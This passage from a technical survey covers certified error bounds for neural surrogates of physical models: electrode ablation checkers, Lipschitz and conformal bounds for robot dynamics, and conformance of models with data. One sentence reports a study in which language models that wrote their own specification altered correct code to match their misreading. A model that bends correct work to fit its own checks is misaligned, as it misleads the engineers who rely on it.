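This is a range claim, the weakest of the four kinds in the first section, and it concerns only the network's forecast. The real temperature that afternoon could have been 50 °C without contradicting the claim. The researchers could not certify a residual and convert it into an error, because the network learned from data and they had no closed equation for everything it predicts.

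The certificate also covers only one starting state. ERA5 provides values on a grid, so Hsiang and colleagues constructed a smooth function from them. The proof applies to that function, which leaves out features smaller than about 80 km. A more useful certificate would cover every starting state within the uncertainty of the measurements, but when the input can vary, the bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers did not attempt such a proof for this network, which has eight layers.

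## An electrode in heart tissue: checking each prediction

Hsiang and colleagues had to pass bounds through every layer of a neural operator to certify it, and most of their certificates covered only one input. An engineer who needs a guarantee for a single answer can check that answer directly, without analyzing the network. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying the factors to confirm the result is easy. A field is harder to check than a list of factors, so the solver has to supply extra evidence with it.

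Dovelos (2026), in *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, developed such a check for a heart treatment in which a catheter applies high-voltage pulses. The pulses kill heart muscle wherever the electric field exceeds a lethal threshold. In the model, a metal electrode 2.5 mm across touches the muscle, with blood above it and a grounded box 50 mm away. The electric potential u satisfies

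∇·(σ∇u) = 0,

where σ is the conductivity. The current at each point is the conductivity times the slope of the potential, and the equation states that no charge builds up anywhere. The solution gives the field throughout the tissue and the impedance, which in this model is the electrode's voltage divided by the total current.

The solver must return a potential field with exactly the right values on the electrode and the ground, and a current field that conserves charge exactly. A separate program, the checker, confirms both properties and calculates guaranteed bounds on the impedance. The solver can be a conventional program, a neural network, or code written by a language model.

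### Two trial fields for one resistor

Take a uniform conductor of length 1 and conductivity 1, with one end at 0 volts and the other at 1 volt. The true potential is x and the true resistance is 1. Suppose that a solver returns the potential x², which is wrong but has the right values at both ends. Its energy, the heat that such a potential would produce per second, is the integral of the conductivity times the squared slope:

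∫₀¹ (2x)² dx = 4/3.

By Dirichlet's principle, the true potential has the least energy of all potentials with the right end values. At 1 volt, the true energy is 1/R, where R is the resistance. So 1/R is at most 4/3, and R is at least 0.75.

The upper bound on R comes from the current. A current that conserves charge must be the same at every point along the conductor, so for a total current of 1 the solver returns 1 everywhere. The energy of this current is the integral of 1², which is 1. By Thomson's principle, the true current has the least energy of all charge-conserving currents with the same total. For a total of 1 that least energy equals R, so R is at most 1. This bound is exact because current can flow along the conductor in only one way. In tissue, current can spread out in many ways, and a wrong pattern gives a higher bound.

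To see why Dirichlet's principle holds here, write the trial potential as x + w, where w = x² − x is the error. The energy is then

∫(1 + w′)² dx = 1 + 2∫w′ dx + ∫(w′)² dx = 1 + 0 + 1/3.

The middle term vanishes because w is 0 at both ends. An error in the potential can therefore only add energy, and the amount added depends on the square of the error in the slope. If that error shrinks to a tenth, the excess energy shrinks to a hundredth.

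Both fields must satisfy their conditions exactly. The potential x/2 has the wrong value at one end and an energy of only 1/4, which would give the false bound that R is at least 4. A current of x, which grows along the conductor without any source, has an energy of 1/3 and would give the false bound that R is at most 1/3. In Dovelos's tests, the checker rejected a potential with a single electrode value off by one billionth of a volt. For the current, the solver supplies a stream function, and the checker computes the current from it with a formula that always conserves charge, much as softmax always gives concentrations that add up to 1. The checker also includes its own rounding errors in the bounds.

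The same two fields give bounds on the field in each part of the tissue. Each field gives the solver a version of the current. By a theorem of Prager and Synge, the squared difference between the two versions equals the sum of their squared errors, so the checker can measure the total error without knowing the true solution. In the conductor, the difference is 2x − 1 and the integral of its square is 1/3, all of it due to the potential.

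With fields from an accurate conventional solver, the checker proved that the impedance lies between 93.950274 and 93.950276 ohms. It also bounded the root-mean-square field in rings of tissue 0.25 mm wide. At 1,000 volts, with a lethal threshold of 700 V/cm, the dead region is between 3.50 and 3.75 mm deep, measured in whole rings. The ring bounds have a median width of about 2%, much looser than the impedance bound, because they depend on the error itself instead of its square and each must allow for all of the model's error being in that one ring.

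### Wrong programs that pass the usual test

Engineers usually check a simulation with a mesh study, in which they solve the problem on finer and finer grids and see whether the result converges. A program that solves the wrong equation can also converge. In a second paper, Dovelos put five one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct solver for the electrode problem. The checker detected all five bugs, although every faulty version passed a mesh study.

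| Bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Certified interval (ohms) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulating instead of grounded | 94.16 | none | rejected |
| Only the electrode's bottom face at the set voltage | 390.9 | none | rejected |
| Tissue and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | 88.62–93.98 | refuted |
| Factor for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 | 40.34–93.98 | refuted |
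| Factor 2π missing in the current | 590.0 | 93.90–93.98 | refuted |

"Rejected" means that the potential had a wrong boundary value, and "refuted" means that the reported impedance lay outside the certified interval. The first bug would be the hardest to notice, because its result differs from the true value by only 0.2%.

These programs returned only a potential, so a separate program, the adapter, calculated a matching current. The upper bound is therefore weak evidence of how well the solver worked, and the solver has to be judged mainly by the lower bound. Even when the potential is zero everywhere except at the boundaries, the adapter produces an almost exact upper bound. The adapter takes about as long to run as an ordinary solver.

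Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the correct solver in this experiment, an 88-line program whose result the checker had certified to within 0.1%. Dovelos also tested two programs by a smaller open model, Qwen 3.8. One crashed, and the other never passed the electrode's voltage to the rest of the equations, so the computed potential fell to zero within one grid cell. The resulting impedance was too low by a factor of 1.5 million, but it changed smoothly as the grid became finer, so the program passed the mesh study. The checker could not refute the reported value because it lay inside the certified interval of 0.00006 to 93.98 ohms, so it classed the value as unsupported. An engineer would probably notice an error this large without a certificate, but a rough check of the impedance's size would miss four of the five bugs. Three programs are too few to estimate how often language models make such mistakes.

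### Networks that combine known solutions

A neural network can supply both fields itself. Dovelos solved the electrode problem for 17 ratios of blood to tissue conductivity, from 1.7 to 3.75, and extracted a reduced basis of six typical patterns for the potential and six for the stream function. A small network takes the conductivity ratio and returns how much of each pattern to include. The program sets the boundary values exactly, so every prediction satisfies the checker's conditions. A second network, with 12 patterns per field and 64 training solutions, also takes the electrode's length as input.

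The table compares the certified intervals with conformal intervals, whose width comes from the errors on held-out examples (see "Robots and measured systems without exact equations"). Dovelos set the conformal intervals to contain the true impedance 90% of the time.

| Network | Test inputs | Certified width, relative to the impedance | True value in certified interval | True value in conformal interval |
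|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Inside the training range | at most 0.0021% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| One input | Outside | 0.8–15% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Two inputs | Inside | at most 0.0019% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two inputs | Outside | 0.27–25% | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Outside the training range, the errors were at least nine times as large as the conformal margin. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) explains that the conformal guarantee applies to new draws from the same data distribution, so these errors don't contradict it. The guarantee from the scenario approach has the same limit. The certificate depends only on the two fields and the equation, so it holds wherever the input came from.

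The one-input network also predicted the impedance directly, as a separate output. This prediction was off by 0.02–0.9% inside the training range and by 19–140% outside it, and the checker refuted it in every test. The impedance calculated from the same network's potential was off by at most 0.00012% inside the range and 1.3% outside. It is more accurate partly because its error scales with the square of the error in the potential.

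### Small voltage errors, useless bounds

Dovelos also trained a Fourier neural operator on the same 64 solutions to predict both fields at every grid point. With the electrode at 1 volt, the median error in one test was 0.36 millivolts and the largest was 9 millivolts. But inside the training range, the certified intervals for the impedance, though valid, were 1,000 to 3,500 times as wide as the impedance itself, which made them useless.

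For example, suppose the network returns the correct potential x in the conductor except at one grid point, where it is 0.001 volts too high. If the neighbouring points are a distance h away on each side, the error adds 2 × 0.001²/h to the energy. With h = 0.01, the energy rises from 1 to 1.0002, and the lower bound on the resistance is 0.9998. With h = 0.000001, the same voltage error raises the energy from 1 to 3, and the lower bound drops to 0.33.

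The electrode's grid had cells as thin as 1 nanometre, because the potential changes sharply where the metal meets an insulating shaft. The grid was rectangular, so the closely spaced lines ran across the whole region and created more than 9,000 cells thinner than 10 nanometres. A voltage error of 0.1 millivolts across 1 nanometre creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre. The reduced-basis networks avoid such false fields because their patterns come from real solutions, which vary smoothly across the thin cells.

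To fix this, Dovelos kept the operator but moved its output to a mesh of 12,911 triangles, with tiny cells only near the electrode's corners. Dovelos then retrained the operator to reduce the error in energy instead of voltage. The table shows the certified widths for the 12 tests inside the training range.

| Version of the operator | Certified width |
|---|---|
| Original grid | 1,000–3,500 times the impedance |
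| Output moved to triangles, no retraining | 2.8–5.1% |
| Retrained on energy | 0.89–1.37% |
| Four times as many training solutions | 0.93–1.30% |
| Also twice as many Fourier modes in each direction | 0.57–0.84% |

Most of the improvement came from the mesh. The extra training solutions hardly helped, but the extra Fourier modes, which let the operator represent finer detail, brought all 12 intervals below the 1% target. Dovelos ran the last two versions after seeing an earlier one's results on the same tests, so new tests might give slightly wider intervals. Outside the training range, the widths of the best version's intervals still ranged from 0.09 to 42 times the impedance.

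### The cost of an answer

The operator takes 0.27 seconds to make a prediction, and the check takes 1.1 seconds. FEniCSx, a widely used conventional package, solves the same problem on the same triangles in 0.7 seconds, and the same check then gives an interval 200,000 to 300,000 times narrower. Including the check, the operator saves about 0.4 of the 1.8 seconds FEniCSx needs but gives a much worse answer, so there is little reason to use it for this problem.

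The balance could shift toward the network on larger problems, because solving time grows faster than checking time. For Dovelos's own solver, checking took 15% as long as solving on a grid of 157,000 points and 4% as long on one of 6.3 million. Dovelos has not yet tested a three-dimensional problem, where a network could save more time.

A certificate for one prediction also doesn't cover the next. The engineer learns that a prediction is poor only after making it, and then needs another way to get an answer. *A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs* (Haasdonk, Kleikamp and colleagues, 2022) describes such a fallback for a reacting fluid in a pipe. Each request goes first to a learned model. If the error bound is above a set tolerance, the request goes to a slower reduced-basis model, and if that model's bound is also too high, to the full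 solver. The slower models' results become new training data.

In one search for the best parameters, the learned model (a kernel method, not a neural network) handled 131 of 157 requests, the reduced-basis model handled 22, and the full solver handled 4. The search took about 24 hours, while 157 full solutions at 3.4 hours each would have taken 22 days. The error bound covers only the difference from the full solver's result, not the full solver's own error. Falling back to the full solver works well for design studies, but not for a controller that needs an answer within milliseconds.

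### Other equations and wrong specifications

The two energy principles apply here because the equation is linear and describes a steady state. Other equations need other bounds. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) derives upper and lower error bounds for any approximation, including for equations whose field changes over time, such as those for heat flow. For waves of a fixed frequency, *SL-GreenNet* (Yang, 2026) accepts or rejects each prediction based on its residual multiplied by a stability factor, but Yang describes the result as an estimate, not a rigorous certificate.

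In *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions*, Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues (2026) used an estimator to decide which predictions to trust for soft magnetic structures governed by nonlinear equations. The estimator sometimes accepted inaccurate predictions and rejected accurate ones.

An engineer can also use a current that does not conserve charge exactly, by adding a term to the bound for the imbalance. Fanaskov, Yu and Rudikov (2024), in *Astral*, trained networks to minimise such a bound, which overestimated the error by an average factor of 1.5 for one equation and 1.7 for another. Dovelos tried a bound of this type on the electrode, with a current calculated by simple averaging, and got no finite upper limit on the impedance, even for an accurate solution. Almost all the imbalance was in two cells 1 nanometre wide. A better current would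 have reduced the imbalance, but an exactly conserved current removes the extra term.

Every certificate also relies on the written specification of the geometry, conductivities and boundary conditions, which is about 220 lines of code for the electrode. If an engineer enters the wrong conductivity, the checker proves accurate bounds for the wrong tissue, so someone who understands the problem still has to read the specification. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write simulation inputs from descriptions of 220 problems. Of the inputs that ran, 41–60% departed from the intended problem, depending on the model, and 68% did for the newer GPT-6 Sol. When the models also wrote the specification, checking against it led some of them to change correct code to match their own misreading of the problem.

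An engineer who knows a quantity only roughly can certify a whole range of values for it. Any weighted average of two valid pairs of fields is also a valid pair, whatever the conductivities, so Dovelos could combine 17 certificates to cover every conductivity ratio from 1.7 to 3.75. Across that range, the depth of the dead region stayed between 3.50 and 3.75 mm. Allowing the lethal threshold to vary from 600 to 800 V/cm widened the depth range to 3.25–4.25 mm, so uncertainty about the tissue matters more here than numerical error.

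For a catheter with two electrodes at 500 volts, the certified depth was 2.75–3.00 mm, while an earlier published model predicted 2.28 mm. The certificate proves that numerical error in Dovelos's calculation does not explain the difference, which must come from different assumptions or from errors in the earlier calculation. Experiments in living hearts gave an average depth of 2.25 mm, but the 95% confidence interval of 1.35–3.14 mm is too wide to show which model is more accurate.

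## Robots and measured systems without exact equations

The electrode certificates depend on the accuracy of the equation behind them, and for many machines engineers have no equation that accurate. A robot's wheels slip, its joints stick and its links bend in ways that nobody can write down exactly. Engineers can record what the robot does, but each measurement covers one state and one action, and a certificate must also cover the states and actions in between.

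### A bound from smoothness

Suppose a network's error is 0.1 at a measured state. If the error can't change quickly from one state to the next, it must be close to 0.1 at nearby states too. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, turned this idea into a formula. Let f(x, u) be the plant's true next state after action u in state x, and g(x, u) the network's prediction. Within a chosen region of states and actions, they define three numbers:

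- L is the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g.
- b is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training example.
- e is the largest error on any training example.

Every point in the region lies within b of an example whose error is at most e, and the error can grow by at most L·b on the way from that example. The worst-case error bound is therefore

ε = L·b + e.

Here L describes the difference between the plant and the network, whereas in the growth formula of the first section it described the network alone. Even if both change steeply with the state, L is small when they change in the same way.

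Knuth and colleagues illustrate the formula with a plant that has one state variable, which they approximate with a straight line for states between −1 and 2. In their example, L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161. The product L·b is about 0.070, and adding e gives the bound ε = 0.1859. If L and e stayed the same, more data would shrink b and lower the bound towards 0.1161. To get below that, the engineer would need a model that fits the training examples better.

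### Estimating L from samples

L depends on the unknown plant, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Draw many pairs of points at random from the region. For each pair, divide the difference between the two errors by the distance between the points. Keep the largest of these slopes.
2. Repeat this to get a list of largest slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This is a probability distribution for largest values that has an upper limit, and the limit is the estimate of L.
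4. Test whether the distribution fits, then add a margin so that the result is at least the true L with a chosen probability.

The theory behind the third step is exact only as the number of pairs in each batch goes to infinity, so for finite batches the chosen probability holds only approximately.

If the estimate of L is too low, the bound is wrong. In the one-dimensional example, if the true L were 0.8, the error could reach 0.8 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or 0.407, which is more than twice the computed bound. The estimate can be too low because random samples can miss the places where the error is steep. If those places make up only a thousandth of the region, 1,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing them all. The slopes measured elsewhere may still fit the distribution well enough to pass the test.

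Some plants have no finite Lipschitz constant L. When a robot arm hits a table, its speed changes abruptly, so two almost identical states just before the impact can lead to very different ones just after it. Noise causes the same problem. If an engineer repeats an action from the same state and gets two different results, the slope between them is infinite. The method therefore requires a plant without randomness.

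### Staying near the data

The formula applies only in the chosen region, but a planner might search for actions outside it. Knuth and colleagues build the region from balls of radius r around the training examples, leaving out examples on which the network does badly. They restrict the planner to points well inside the region, which prevents it from exploiting large errors far from the data.

They also keep the error from growing over time. After each step, the controller measures the plant's real state and looks for an action that the network predicts will lead to the next state in the plan. The plant ends up within ε of that state. The controller repeats this from the plant's new state, so the gap between plan and plant never exceeds ε, however long the plan is.

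This only works if the robot can correct every state variable in a single step, which requires at least as many independent controls as state variables. An arm whose motors set the speed of each joint meets this requirement if its state consists of the joint angles, but a car doesn't because it can't move sideways. To prove that the correcting action exists, the researchers need two more Lipschitz constants, which describe the network. They chose a 97.5% probability that each of the three estimates holds, which gives a 92.7% probability that all three hold.

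In a test with two state variables, ε was 0.215. Over 70 random tasks, the plant never strayed more than 0.199 from the plan. With an ordinary planner, which ignored the region and the correction requirement, the plant strayed by 8.7 on average. For a drone with six state variables and six controls, ε was 0.134, and none of 500 different plans around obstacles led to a collision.

All these plants were simulations, and the drone needed nine million training examples near hovering. An even grid of nine million points over 12 variables has fewer than four values per variable. The distance b therefore shrinks very slowly as data are added, and the method depends on a small L.

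### Gaps that depend on the state

A single ε makes a controller equally cautious everywhere, although most models are worse in some states than in others. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap replaced ε with a simulation-gap function γ(x, u) in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024). They start with a simple set of equations for the plant and a detailed physics simulator. They run both for one time step from each state on a dense grid, with every allowed input, and record the difference. They then fit the lowest function that lies on or above all the recorded differences, and add the Lipschitz constant times the grid spacing to cover the states in between.

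Sangeerth and colleagues say the result has "100% correctness guarantees", but they estimate the Lipschitz constants from data, so the guarantee can fail in the same way as the bound from Knuth's group.

In one test, a controller had to keep a pendulum's angle between 0 and 0.2 radians. A controller designed for the equations alone let the pendulum leave this range in the PyBullet simulator. One that also accounted for the gap between the equations and the simulator kept it inside, though from a smaller set of starting states. Spacing the grid points five times more closely reduced the largest gap in angular speed from 0.203 to 0.056.

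The method assumes that the simulator always gives the same result, but many simulators include random sensor noise and motor errors. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, steered a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, past obstacles in the Gazebo simulator. With a controller based on the older gap function, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. They then ran the simulator 1,000 times for every sampled state and input and bounded the gap between the equations and the average result. With a controller based on this new gap function, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

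The researchers calculate that the guarantee holds with a probability of 95.95%, but it applies only to averages. Half of the runs could drift left into one obstacle and half right into another, while the average passed safely between them. The bound is also very loose. It allows a gap of about 0.11 in each position coordinate per step, while the robot moves only 0.01 per step at full speed. No controller could resist a disturbance that pushed the robot that far in the same direction at every step. The 1,000 runs without a collision are therefore better evidence that this controller is safe than the bound is. If the true collision rate were above 0.3%, the chance of seeing no collisions in 1,000 runs would be less than 5%.

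Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, used a neural network as the gap function, so they did not have to guess its shape beforehand. This makes the allowance for states between the samples larger, because it now includes the network's own Lipschitz constant, which they set to 10. For a robot that can drive in any direction, the fitted gap was at most 0.11 in one coordinate. The allowance adds about 0.20, for a total of 0.31, while the robot moves at most 0.3 in that coordinate per step. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half.

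The researchers measured the gap between simple equations and a simulator, although all three titles refer to the gap between simulation and reality. The TurtleBot, the other robot and the pendulum existed only in software. To extend the bound to hardware, an engineer would have to add the simulator's own error, which can be found only by measuring the real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues name this as future work.

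### Ranking the errors

Conformal prediction needs no Lipschitz constant and allows for noise and sudden jumps. Suppose an engineer runs a robot 99 times, notes the largest prediction error in each run and sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the next run is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than the 90th of the original 99 errors, which the engineer uses as the bound. In general, for n calibration runs and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

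The 90% is an average over all sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. For a particular set, the true figure typically lies between 84% and 96%. As with the scenario approach, the bound does not limit the errors in the remaining runs.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to extend Wu and colleagues' safety proofs for cars and drones to systems whose true dynamics are unknown and random. Ma's group trains a network to predict the next state and feeds each prediction back into the network to predict a whole run.

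Calibration runs of the real system (here a simulator) give an error margin for each step, which expands each predicted state into a set of states. A starting state passes the check if none of the sets along its predicted run contains an unsafe state.

The margins have to hold at all steps together. One method is to divide the permitted failure rate among the steps. For a total of 10% and 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%, which requires at least 499 calibration runs. With 1,000 runs, the margin at each step is the second-largest error at that step. Another method is to multiply a run's error at each step by a weight, take the largest result as the run's score, and rank the runs by score. Ma and colleagues tried both methods with 1,000 calibration runs, setting aside 100 of them to choose the weights for the second. The two gave similar guarantees in most tasks.

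They then checked 2,000 new starting states and combined the uncertainties:

probability of a safe run ≥ (p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))(1 − α)(1 − δ).

Here p is the share of starting states that pass, N is 2,000, α is 0.1 and δ, which allows for an unrepresentative sample of starting states, is 0.05. The square root is then 0.030. Even if every starting state passes, the formula gives 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, so the guarantee can't exceed 83%.

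Researchers tested the method on seven simulated tasks and compared it with five older ways of training safe controllers. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, none of the older methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the new controller's guarantee lasted at least 50. In two drone tasks, two of the older methods gave guarantees that lasted about as long, but only because their drones had learned to stay in place.

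The proof has a gap because it assumes that the margins hold with 90% probability from every starting state, whereas ranking gives 90% only on average over all of them. For example, the margins could always hold from 90% of starting states and never from the other 10%. An engineer can avoid the stronger assumption by subtracting both risks from 100% instead of multiplying the probabilities. If all 2,000 sampled starting states pass the check, at most about 3% of all starting states would fail it and at most 10% of runs leave their sets, so at least about 87% of runs are safe. If only half pass, subtraction gives 37% and the formula gives 40%, so the formula can slightly overstate the share of safe runs.

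The ranking argument also requires exchangeability, which means that the new run was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence. A new controller, a heavier load or a worn bearing breaks this condition, as inputs outside the training range did for Dovelos's electrode networks. The engineer then has to recalibrate.

### Three degrees of conformance

Instead of placing a margin around each prediction, an engineer can put the uncertainty inside the model and enlarge it until the model can account for every measurement. Control engineers call such a model conformant. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define three degrees, from weakest to strongest:

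- Reachset conformance: at every step, the plant's output lies in the model's reachable set for that step.
- Trace conformance: for every sequence of outputs the plant produces, some single run of the model produces the same sequence.
- Simulation conformance: some single run of the model reproduces both the outputs and the full sequence of internal states.

A simplified version of their example shows how the two weaker degrees, reachset conformance and trace conformance, differ. In a model, a cart stands still, either 1 cm to the left or 1 cm to the right of a mark, so the reachable set at every step consists of these two positions. Suppose a sensor records the real cart on the right and then on the left. The model is reachset-conformant with this recording because both measurements lie in the reachable sets, but it is not trace-conformant because the cart in the model never moves.

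The type of conformance determines which proofs carry over from the model to the real system. With reachset conformance, an engineer who proves that the model never goes beyond 2 cm knows that the real cart doesn't either. The model also never moves from one step to the next, but this property doesn't carry over, because the real cart does move. Claims about how outputs change over time need trace conformance. If a claim concerns a state that no output reveals, such as a joint's speed when the sensors report only angles, the engineer needs simulation conformance and has to measure the full state to establish it.

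Lützow and colleagues keep the existing model and add uncertain quantities to it, such as an unknown force or sensor noise, each with its own limit. They then find the limits that make the reachable sets as small as possible while accounting for all the recordings, by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If the only uncertain quantity is sensor noise and the model's prediction errors are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, the limit is 0.5. They replace a nonlinear model with a linear approximation around each predicted run and add further uncertainty to cover the approximation error.

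The test used a simulated pendulum 5% longer than the one in the model. The table gives the share of new runs for which each fitted model met each condition.

| Model fitted for | Reachset (%) | Trace (%) | Simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace conformance | 99 | 98 | 5 |
| Simulation conformance | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The reachable sets here were nearly the same size under trace conformance as under reachset conformance. Simulation conformance made them larger, by 67% in each output dimension for a simulated drone.

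### Why past data are not enough

An engineer can always enlarge the limits until the model contains every recording. This proves something about those recordings and nothing about the next one. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the n recorded ones, and the engineer has fitted d limits, the average probability that the model accounts for it is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

To see why, suppose we add the new run to the recordings and fit the limits again. At most d of the n + 1 runs determine the result, and leaving out any other run would not change it. The old limits can therefore fail for the new run only if it is one of those d runs. Since the order of the runs is random, the chance of this is at most d/(n + 1). With a single limit, this is the ranking argument, because the limit is the largest of n errors and a new error has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it.

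A stronger version of the guarantee also limits the chance that the recorded runs are unrepresentative. For the pendulum, which has five limits, 500 recorded runs are enough to say with more than 99.9999% confidence that the model accounts for at least 95% of future runs. Raising the 95% to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

Lützow and colleagues also used measurements from a large KUKA industrial robot with six joints. The model consisted of the robot's equations of motion and a friction formula fitted to two of the recordings. They took windows of five steps, or half a second, from the other 34 recordings and fitted seven limits to 200 of these windows. The trace-conformant model reproduced about 98% of new windows, compared with a guaranteed average of 97%.

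These results come from real hardware, but they cover only short predictions, and the new windows came from the same 34 recordings as the old ones. A different task might well need wider limits. Longer predictions were difficult in some tests. In the model fitted for simulation conformance, the allowance for error in the linear approximation grew without limit over several steps because friction changes very steeply near zero speed.

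### A brake before and after a software update

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies reachset conformance to a car brake on a test bench. The team recorded eight braking runs of 1.5 seconds each, with the brake cold or hot, dry, wet or corroded. They used six runs to fit six limits, and the resulting reachable sets also contained the other two runs.

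The result looks good, but it comes from only two runs. With six limits and six runs, the formula guarantees an average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. A guarantee of 95% would take 119 runs. Lützow and colleagues write that a useful guarantee would need many more runs, with different brake pressures too. All eight runs used the same sequence of commanded pressures, so more runs like these wouldn't extend the guarantee to a driver who brakes gently.

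The team then doubled the gain of the pressure controller, as a software update might, and recorded another run. The pressure rose faster than before, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it left the old model's reachable sets, which had contained all eight earlier runs. To contain the new run as well, they had to raise the limit on one uncertain quantity from 1.30 to 1.71 and on another from 0.27 to 0.73. They didn't have to start again, because the linear program can enlarge the old limits using only the new data. Until such data exist, an engineer can widen the limits by judgement, but without a statistical guarantee.

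The brake study also includes a learned dynamics model. The researchers treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict the next pressure from the last ten measured and commanded pressures. They then added 18 uncertain quantities, 16 of them inside the network. After fitting, only two of the 18 had limits above zero. The reachable sets contained all eight pressure recordings but were wider than those of the physics-based model. With 18 limits and eight runs, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee for a ninth run. The researchers had also trained the network on the same eight runs.

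Engineers can combine conformant models of separate parts. If the real pressure always lies in the network's reachable set, and a friction model's reachable set contains the real torque for any given pressure, then feeding the pressure set into the friction model gives a set that contains the real torque. Lützow and colleagues prove this for parts in series, in parallel and in feedback loops. Different teams can therefore test their own components before anyone assembles the machine. This makes the final set wider, because each team has to allow for its own worst case, even if the worst cases never occur together.

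### Certified sets on a real robot

Calculating reachable sets used to be too slow for a robot that has to replan as it moves. Shen and Chou (2026) made it fast enough in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. They describe each set by a centre, a matrix and an interval for the remaining error. The number of coefficients stays fixed, so a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. They use Taylor models with an error interval for known equations and CROWN's linear bounds for neural networks.

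Their calculation is also differentiable, so the program can compute how each set would change if a network's weights or the planned actions changed slightly. Shen and Chou use this during training to penalise large reachable sets along with prediction errors, and during planning to adjust the actions so that the robot completes the task and the sets stay small.

They tested the planner on a simulated drone and on pushing a T-shaped object into position, the latter in simulation and with a real robot. Pushing is a natural task for a learned model because the way the object slides and turns depends on friction. In the real-world example they illustrate, the robot completed the task while the planner calculated a new certified set each time it replanned.

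The sets enclose the states the learned model can reach from a small box around the measured state. Shen and Chou list modelling errors as one source of uncertainty, but for planning they represent the uncertainty only by this box. Suppose the learned model is x⁺ = 0.5x and the starting state lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The certified set after one step is −0.05 to 0.05. If the real system follows x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.2, its next state lies between 0.15 and 0.25, outside the certified set.

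A successful push doesn't rule out errors of this kind, because the planner measures the real state again before each new plan and can correct a wrong prediction before the error builds up. The hardware test is good evidence that the method runs fast enough and that the model was accurate enough for that task with regular corrections, but it doesn't bound the model's error. A small reachable set doesn't bound it either, because the training penalty favours networks that bring nearby states together, whether or not the real object behaves that way. The prediction loss counteracts this only where there are data.

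The recordings from such a test could supply the missing margin. After each step, the engineer can compare the measured state with the prediction, then use the ranking rule or the formula ε = L·b + e to bound the one-step error. The planner would add this bound to the set at every step. In the example, the one-step error is 0.2, so the set after one step becomes −0.25 to 0.25 and contains the plant's true state. Over many steps the set approaches −0.4 to 0.4, because the model halves it each time before the margin widens it. If the model enlarged differences by 10% per step, the set would reach ±3.4 after ten steps and keep growing, so the planner would have to measure the state and start again long before that.
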